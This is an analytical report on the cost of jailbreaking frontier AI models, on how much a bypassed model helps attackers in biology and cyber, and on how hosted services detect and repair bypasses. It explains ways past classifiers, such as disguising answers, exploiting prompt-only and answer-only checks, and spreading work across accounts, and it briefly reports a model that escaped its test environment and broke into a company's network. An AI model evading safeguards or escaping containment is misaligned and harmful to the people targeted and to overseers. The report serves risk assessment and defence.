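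Two of the four companies' flagship models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were vulnerable to universal attacks. Against Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's were. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain against the other two flagships, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

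FAR.AI's headline prices are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages, found by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. A real attacker needs only one and doesn't know in advance where to look. For this case FAR.AI uses a second estimate, which is roughly

cost = c × a × m × r

where c is the price of one query, a is the average number of queries spent on each candidate attack, m is the number of candidates the attacker tries before finding one that works, and r corrects for candidates that are near-copies of each other. The correction matters because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated attacks.

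The attacker can save money by first testing each candidate on eight requests and discarding it if fewer than four succeed. Only candidates that pass get the full test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish reliably between success rates of 75% and 85%. If one candidate in ten passes the first test, the attacker needs an average of about 18 queries per candidate instead of 103. The table shows the resulting prices.

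| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

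Excluding biology, an attacker who skipped the quick test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The prices depend heavily on the method, but the models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions FAR.AI tried.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 attack on Grok achieves. It says the attack extracts harmful information in every domain, but the search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The announcement also lists a $24 price for Grok in the cyber domain, which appears to be an average like the $58. The corresponding price in the table is $206.

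FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is an estimated minimum price for a jailbreak, based on a search that found none. When a search of n random candidates finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, and FAR.AI converts this limit into a minimum price. The figure therefore depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the safeguards, and a longer search that also failed would have produced a higher figure. It applies only to attacks of the kind FAR.AI tested.

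### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI did not test attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses. It says these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but cost much more to run. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

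Different testing methods largely explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two companies' models when the UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it tested. The institute's experts can spend hours developing a new attack for a particular model, while FAR.AI's software recombined known ones. The institute's report also covers only models released up to October 2025, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's results don't rule out narrow jailbreaks like the one reported for Fable 5 in June.

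The prices cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the cost of FAR.AI's software, which an attacker who didn't already have it would need to build or replace with manual work. FAR.AI therefore uses the prices to compare models rather than to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

Grading errors are another problem. FAR.AI used AI systems to grade the responses and checked their grades against human judgements of 600 attempts. The AI graders rarely counted a failure as a success, but they missed about 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% in biology, below the 75% cut-off. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the same method found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the failure to find any on the four main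 models is weaker evidence than it seems.

However, missed jailbreaks don't explain the gap between the two groups. Human reviewers also checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no real jailbreaks.

FAR.AI did not check whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. It tested the models in ordinary chat, without tools or the ability to act over many steps, so its cyber results may not apply to a model that carries out attacks itself.

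### Why some models are harder to bypass

The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into them.

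The low correlation shows that capability explains little, but not that investment explains the rest, and nobody has published figures for what each company spends. Comparing subjects within the same model gives better evidence, since the model is equally intelligent in each. Bypassing the safeguards took five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other requests, and Davies attributes the gap to the companies' dedicated work on a small set of dangerous subjects.

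FAR.AI saw a similar pattern between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks the expert found in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A general improvement in Grok's judgement would probably have reduced the number in more than one domain.

*AI Security Leaderboard* also records how often each provider's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. All four providers blocked at least 80% of biology requests. Anthropic blocked every request in every domain, while Google and xAI blocked no explosives or cyber requests. OpenAI blocked most cyber requests but very few chemical ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the chemical attacks, so blocking at this stage is not the only defence that works. But the two weaker models, from Google and xAI, were most resistant in biology, the only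 domain where their providers blocked most requests in advance.

Money and effort probably explain only part of why some safeguards are harder to bypass than others. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the provider can block more without annoying legitimate users. This makes safeguards on biological weapons easier to maintain than those on computer security. Greater capability can also make a model easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language that a weaker monitoring system does not.

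Rankings by security companies also show that capable models are not always resistant to attack. In F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 on capability but 24th on a security index, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sixth on capability but 28th on security. Open weights are not the only reason for poor scores, since the closed model Grok 4.5 showed a similar gap and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 ranked ninth on capability and tenth on security.

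If investment is the main cause, a very cheap jailbreak is usually a sign that the developer has not done the work its competitors have. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that the strongest systems it tested seem to reflect more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This supports delaying such a model until the developer has done that work, rather than withholding it permanently. Davies cautions that attackers have improved whenever defenders have, and thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

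### What counts as minimal effort

FAR.AI calls a safeguard weak if finding a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, and strong if it costs more than $5,000. A reasonable definition of "minimal effort" is therefore finding a universal jailbreak for a safety-critical subject for less than $500 in fees, or in less than an hour using public methods.

Grok 4.5 met this definition in July 2026 in every domain except biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for chemical, radiological and nuclear, and explosives requests, and narrowly missed it for cyber, at $581. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met it in every domain FAR.AI tested, because the 15-minute jailbreak was public and needed no changes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it in any domain.

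Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may not need to be jailbroken for some cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. The testers also ran closed American models, but switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not compare the models' safeguards.

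The evidence on Moonshot's models is weaker for biology. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that the British testing company Mindgard got instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings from Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Aliyeva describes the techniques as sophisticated but does not give success rates or say how long they took, so the finding does not show that the bypass took little effort.

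A government or an organised criminal group could easily afford $14,200, and could also hire people to develop new attacks. The difference between a $58 jailbreak and one that costs more than $14,200 matters most for individuals and small groups with little money or expertise.

These prices are already somewhat out of date. By December 2026, iAfrica was reporting results for Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 series. For these newer models, Gray Swan's rate of breaks per attempt is a better guide than FAR.AI's prices, although it measures something easier to achieve. In the November contest, the easiest model to break was broken 38 times as often per message as the hardest. If one harmful answer were enough to count as a bypass, a patient attacker could probably get past even the hardest model. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 50% chance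 of succeeding within 231 messages.

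## What a bypassed model gives an attacker

Most jailbreak tests end once the model gives an answer that looks harmful. Such an answer leads to harm only if it is correct, the attacker can act on it, and it is better than what the attacker could have found elsewhere. A laboratory procedure with a serious mistake fails. A correct procedure may still fail if the attacker has never worked in a laboratory, and one that appears in every textbook adds nothing. The uplift term, u, in the formula for expected harm covers all three conditions.

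### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

Bypassing a model's safeguards can make its answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax*, by Kristina Nikolić and her colleagues, named this loss and measured it with questions whose answers are easy to check. Real weapons questions are unsuitable because only an expert can grade the answers. Without an unguarded copy of the model, it is also impossible to tell whether the jailbreak or the model itself caused a poor answer.

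The researchers made models refuse harmless questions in three ways. They gave some of Meta's Llama models a standing instruction to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's safeguards. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those problems Claude could solve in that form, so that odd wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

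They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated the tax for each as

tax = (A − J) / A

where A is the accuracy of the original model and J is its accuracy when a jailbreak gets it to answer. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The worst jailbreak reduced the mid-sized Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by 92%. The model normally got 94% of the school problems right, so that loss would leave it with about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the worst loss was 26%, although some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. The size of the loss had no clear connection with how often a jailbreak worked, and it was no smaller for larger models and no greater for harder problems.

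An attacker can choose which jailbreak to use, so the smallest loss of accuracy matters more than the typical loss. But the jailbreaks that reduced accuracy least were not always reliable. One that preserved the Llama model's accuracy got it to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions.

Even a moderate tax compounds over a long task. Suppose an attack needs ten correct answers in a row. If the unguarded model gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is about 60%. With a tax of 26%, the chance falls to about 3%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the attacker can't spot them, which is more plausible for a novice than for an expert.

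Newer models seem to lose much less ability when jailbroken. Struppek and colleagues, who jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, found that it kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, though they published no figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found little loss of accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found smaller losses in more capable Claude models. This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, but they compared three sizes of one older model family. A developer deciding whether to release a leading model should therefore assume that a good jailbreak gives access to most of its ability.

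### What novices achieved in a laboratory

A correct answer may still be of little use to the person who receives it. The best evidence on this in biology is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

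Hong and colleagues gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to measuring what a novice would gain from a successful bypass.

The main test was whether participants could complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

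Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further on average in each of the four main tasks, even when they didn't finish. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

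In the transcripts, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task. These errors may partly explain why the models didn't help more, since novices may not have known enough to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

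The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Participants also used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and novices may have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project.

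The trial gives only a ratio, so an assessor also needs an attacker's chance of success without AI to work out u. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000, and that the estimate for a single task applies to a whole attack. If AI multiplies the chance by 1.42, u is about 0.00004, below the 0.00006 at which the weakly guarded model in the worked example becomes a net liability. If AI multiplies it by 2.62, u is about 0.00016, well above that level. If the chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, u is far below that level even at the higher ratio. The best available trial therefore doesn't establish whether a model from mid-2025 was dangerous enough to withhold, let alone a model from late 2026.

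### Attacks on simulated networks

A person who wants to grow a virus has to do the laboratory work, but a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. It can also test each step within seconds and try something else if the step fails, so an occasional wrong answer matters less.

AISI measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group, became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

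In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Neither range had anyone defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore showed that AI could take over a small, poorly defended network once inside, but provided little evidence about well-defended ones.

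AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

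AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for these runs, so the results don't describe the public versions. They are, however, a good guide to what an attacker could get from a complete bypass. The testers gave each model only a goal, which someone with little expertise could in principle have done too.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows's main defences against password theft because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real attacker would first have to get into the network, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person do this.

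Other tests also found a large improvement with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an OpenAI assessment in which Astra found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system. Within 12 hours, it had developed a working way for an ordinary user to gain greater control of the machine.

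Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). According to Socket, the successful attacks involved browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest category.

These abilities matter here only if a jailbreak can keep working throughout a long attack, and at least one could. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked even in multi-step tasks. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.5 could complete The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Six hours of expert work therefore gave repeatable access to a model that could sometimes do 20 hours of expert work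 by itself. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was secure.

### Known cases of misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Claude is a hosted model that Anthropic trains to refuse such work, so the attackers had to bypass its safeguards to run the campaign as they did. Skilled hackers can spy on the same targets without AI, though probably more slowly and with more people.

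Booz Allen lists two further cases from the summer of 2026. In July, an AI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face. No outsider had jailbroken it, so the incident is evidence of what models can do to a real network rather than of misuse. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

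Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed much of the problem to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

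The NCSC was most concerned about ARTEX, a program that companies can use to test their own security. It connects to language models and coordinates several AI agents during an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) cites an FBI notice that attackers had used ARTEX against organisations worldwide since at least August.

Attackers reportedly also used ARTEX against the European Commission, which detected the attack on 22 October. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, and its spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) explains that the program's original repository had disappeared that month after reports of misuse, but copies were still available.

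In late November, a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions led to the shutdown of online welfare services. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it AI-enabled but did not describe what the AI had done (Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The attack is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, or even about how much AI helps attackers.

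Jailbreaks of well-guarded models seem to play a small part in the attacks the NCSC describes. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to get past a provider's classifiers. The NCSC has seen Russian attackers adapt and retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Buying access from a reseller may help an attacker avoid a provider's customer checks, but the model might still refuse.

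The public record of misuse is probably incomplete, however. A provider can watch for misuse on its own service, but nobody can do the same for models that people run privately. The record also leaves out attackers who jailbreak a hosted model without being noticed.

The NCSC also emphasized that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The tools changed the speed, scale and cost of the attacks, which can still cause a lot of harm. If AI lets a criminal attack 100 companies in the time it once took to attack ten, the number of victims could rise tenfold, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. An assessor who checks only whether a model can do something new will miss this harm.

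### The substitution argument

If attackers can get the same help from another model, a jailbreak adds little to the harm they can do. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly with this argument. It is often correct, and the attacks with open models are good evidence for it. Few people would spend hours jailbreaking a hosted model to get help that a free one gives on request.

Several open-weight models, including Kimi K3, do give such help. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's cyber tests, but a few retries got past the refusals.

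Open models are also cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of use cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, though neither got as far as the best closed models.

But developers help create the alternatives they later cite, so total risk can keep rising even if each new model adds little. In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to a small group. Within weeks, AISI found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic was citing GPT-5.5 in defence of Fable 5.

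A careful comparison would also include the effort of using the alternative. If the rival model refuses the same request, the attacker has to jailbreak that model too, so it is a good substitute only if jailbreaking it is easy. A rival's hosted model may become a worse substitute when its developer improves the safeguards, but an open-weight model will not, because the copies people have already downloaded stay the same.

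Attackers pay resellers for illegal access to hosted models, which suggests that open models are not perfect substitutes. Some may prefer not to run a model themselves, but others are probably paying for greater ability.

### How long attackers would have to wait

The substitution argument is weakest for the newest models, because nothing equivalent may be available for months. AISI measured how long leading open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

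The ranges provide weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has only a few of them, but they show that a lag of several months can leave a large gap in capability. Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones two months before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11. At that time, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have given an attacker capabilities that no open model could.

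AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones. The real gap could be larger, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved much faster than this trend, and AISI's results don't show how soon open models will make a similar jump. Kimi K3, which came out in July and overtook GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

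In the worked example, the weakly guarded model with high uplift caused $810 million of expected harm in a year. If an equally capable open model appeared after four months and attackers switched to it, only about $270 million of that harm would be due to the original model, or about $470 million if the open model took seven months to appear. Both figures are below the original model's annual benefit of $500 million, so it might seem worth deploying.

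That comparison is unfair, because legitimate users can switch to the open model too. If the original model's benefit also lasts only four months, it is worth about $170 million, still less than the harm. A substitute that is equally good for everyone only makes the net loss smaller. The loss can become a gain only if attackers switch more readily than other users. This could happen, since a company may pay extra for a reliable service while a criminal may prefer a model that nobody monitors.

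According to AISI, the lag also gives defenders time to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A universal jailbreak takes away most of that time if it comes in the first week after release, but may take away none if it comes seven months later.

How much a few months matter also depends on the attack. A flaw in widely used software may be useful to a criminal only until the developer fixes it, so early access to a better model could help a great deal. Someone who spends several years trying to make a biological weapon could wait for an open model to catch up. AISI measured the lag only for cyber abilities, and it may be quite different in biology.

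## How a hosted service can limit the damage of a bypass

An attacker who jailbreaks a hosted model still has to send every request to a company that can block it, log it and close the attacker's account. In the formula for expected harm, checks before the attacker gets an answer lower p, and measures that stop the attacker afterwards raise d.

### From request to repair

Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical and uses a jailbreak to hide the purpose. The provider has trained the model to refuse such requests, but this safeguard fails when the prompt doesn't resemble the requests the model learned to refuse.

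An input classifier scores how harmful a request seems before the model answers, and the service blocks any request that scores above a threshold chosen by the provider. With Fable 5, Anthropic passes a blocked request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. An attacker who then jailbreaks Opus 4.8 gets only the weaker model's help. The classifier fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, for example because the attacker has scattered it through innocent text.

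An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. The classifier fails if the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. The software around the classifier can also fail. In a test that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

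If the answer gets through, the provider can still discover the attack by analysing stored prompts and answers from many requests and flagging suspicious accounts. This fails if the provider keeps no records, the attacker spreads the work over several accounts, or the attack ends before anyone notices.

The provider then uses the evidence to suspend the account. This stops further help through that account, but the attacker keeps the answers already received and may have another. The suspended account may also belong to someone else. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

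Finally, the provider repairs the weakness by using examples of the successful jailbreak to train a classifier that blocks it for all users. The repair fails if a small change to the technique gets past the classifier. The classifier can also block additional legitimate requests.

### How well classifiers work

Much of the public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic's tests of its own. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In chemistry, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model without refusal training uses the list to write example requests and answers. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples, applies known jailbreaks to them, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger,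 developers can change the list and generate new examples.

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got six answers in full detail across all of their reports.

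The prototype was unusable, however, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

These two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. The 2025 results therefore didn't show that a usable classifier could withstand a long attack by people.

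A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), reports that attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a practical version of the first design. These were attacks that got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give on six or more of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. The main weakness was that one classifier checked only the prompt and the other checked only the answer, so attackers could get the model to write an answer that looked harmless without the prompt.

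Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to get past but took 50% more compute. To reduce that, they added a first classifier that uses little compute. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute.

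| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

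If the first design adds about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the final version adds less than 1%. The extra compute is therefore a poor reason for a company to leave such checks out.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. This is better evidence that checking the whole exchange helps, but Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

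The result also depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the final version that worked on all eight questions. But the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six (75%), which is close to FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack by a well-equipped expert.

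Classifiers can also reduce the value of the jailbreaks that get past them. The researchers tested two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The relative losses in accuracy, or jailbreak taxes, were 34% and 56%. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

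### Whether the layers fail together

Layers multiply protection only if their failures are independent. Suppose an input check and an output check each miss 10% of attacks. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(input check misses) × P(output check misses, given that the input check missed)

If an input check and an output check each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the output check misses half of the attacks that the input check missed, 5% get through. If it misses all of them, 10% get through, the same as with the input check alone.

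Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share blind spots. Checks also tend to fail together when attackers differ in skill. If one attacker in ten can get past every check and the other nine can't get past any, each check fails against 10% of attackers, and so does any number of checks combined. Attackers also search for prompts that get past every layer at once, so a test on a fixed collection of old attacks will tend to overstate the protection.

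*Constitutional Classifiers* reports how much each layer of protection reduced harmful answers to a sample of the prompts people had used to attack the prototype. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. That figure is low, probably because participants had reworded many questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training did. But these figures don't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because that depends on how many attacks the output classifier would miss by itself.

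The 2026 paper has more direct evidence. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that a provider gains more by adding a different kind of check than by adding another of the same kind. No attacker in this test was adapting to the probe, however, so the advantage could be smaller against a determined attacker.

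Later monitoring could be even more independent, because a pattern across many requests may reveal something that no single exchange does. But human review can depend on automated detection. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. An attack that the automated systems miss, both at the time and later, may never reach a human reviewer.

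### Catching an attacker in time

Monitoring has to catch an attacker before the attack is complete. If the provider has the same chance, h, of catching the attacker on each day, the chance that an attack lasting T days escapes is

(1 − h)ᵀ

Suppose h is 5%. Then an attacker who needs the model for 60 days escapes about 5% of the time, while one who needs it for 15 hours escapes about 97%. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took a little over 15 hours. Monitoring is therefore much more useful against a slow project, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon, than against a fast, automated cyberattack. Almost all the protection against a fast attack has to come from checks that work immediately.

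Speed also matters when many people use the same jailbreak, because it keeps working until the provider learns of it and fixes it. Suppose 20 people a day use a published jailbreak. If the provider takes ten days to learn of it and another 14 to fix it, people will use it 480 times. If the provider takes one day to learn of it and two more to fix it, they will use it 60 times.

### Keeping records for 30 days

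On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. It already kept records of consumer use, so the change affected organisations whose agreements had let them use Claude without Anthropic storing anything. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage campaigns can also consist of requests that look ordinary individually.

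A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. That is long enough to cover an attack that lasts a few weeks, but in a year-long project, the early requests may be deleted before the later ones arouse suspicion.

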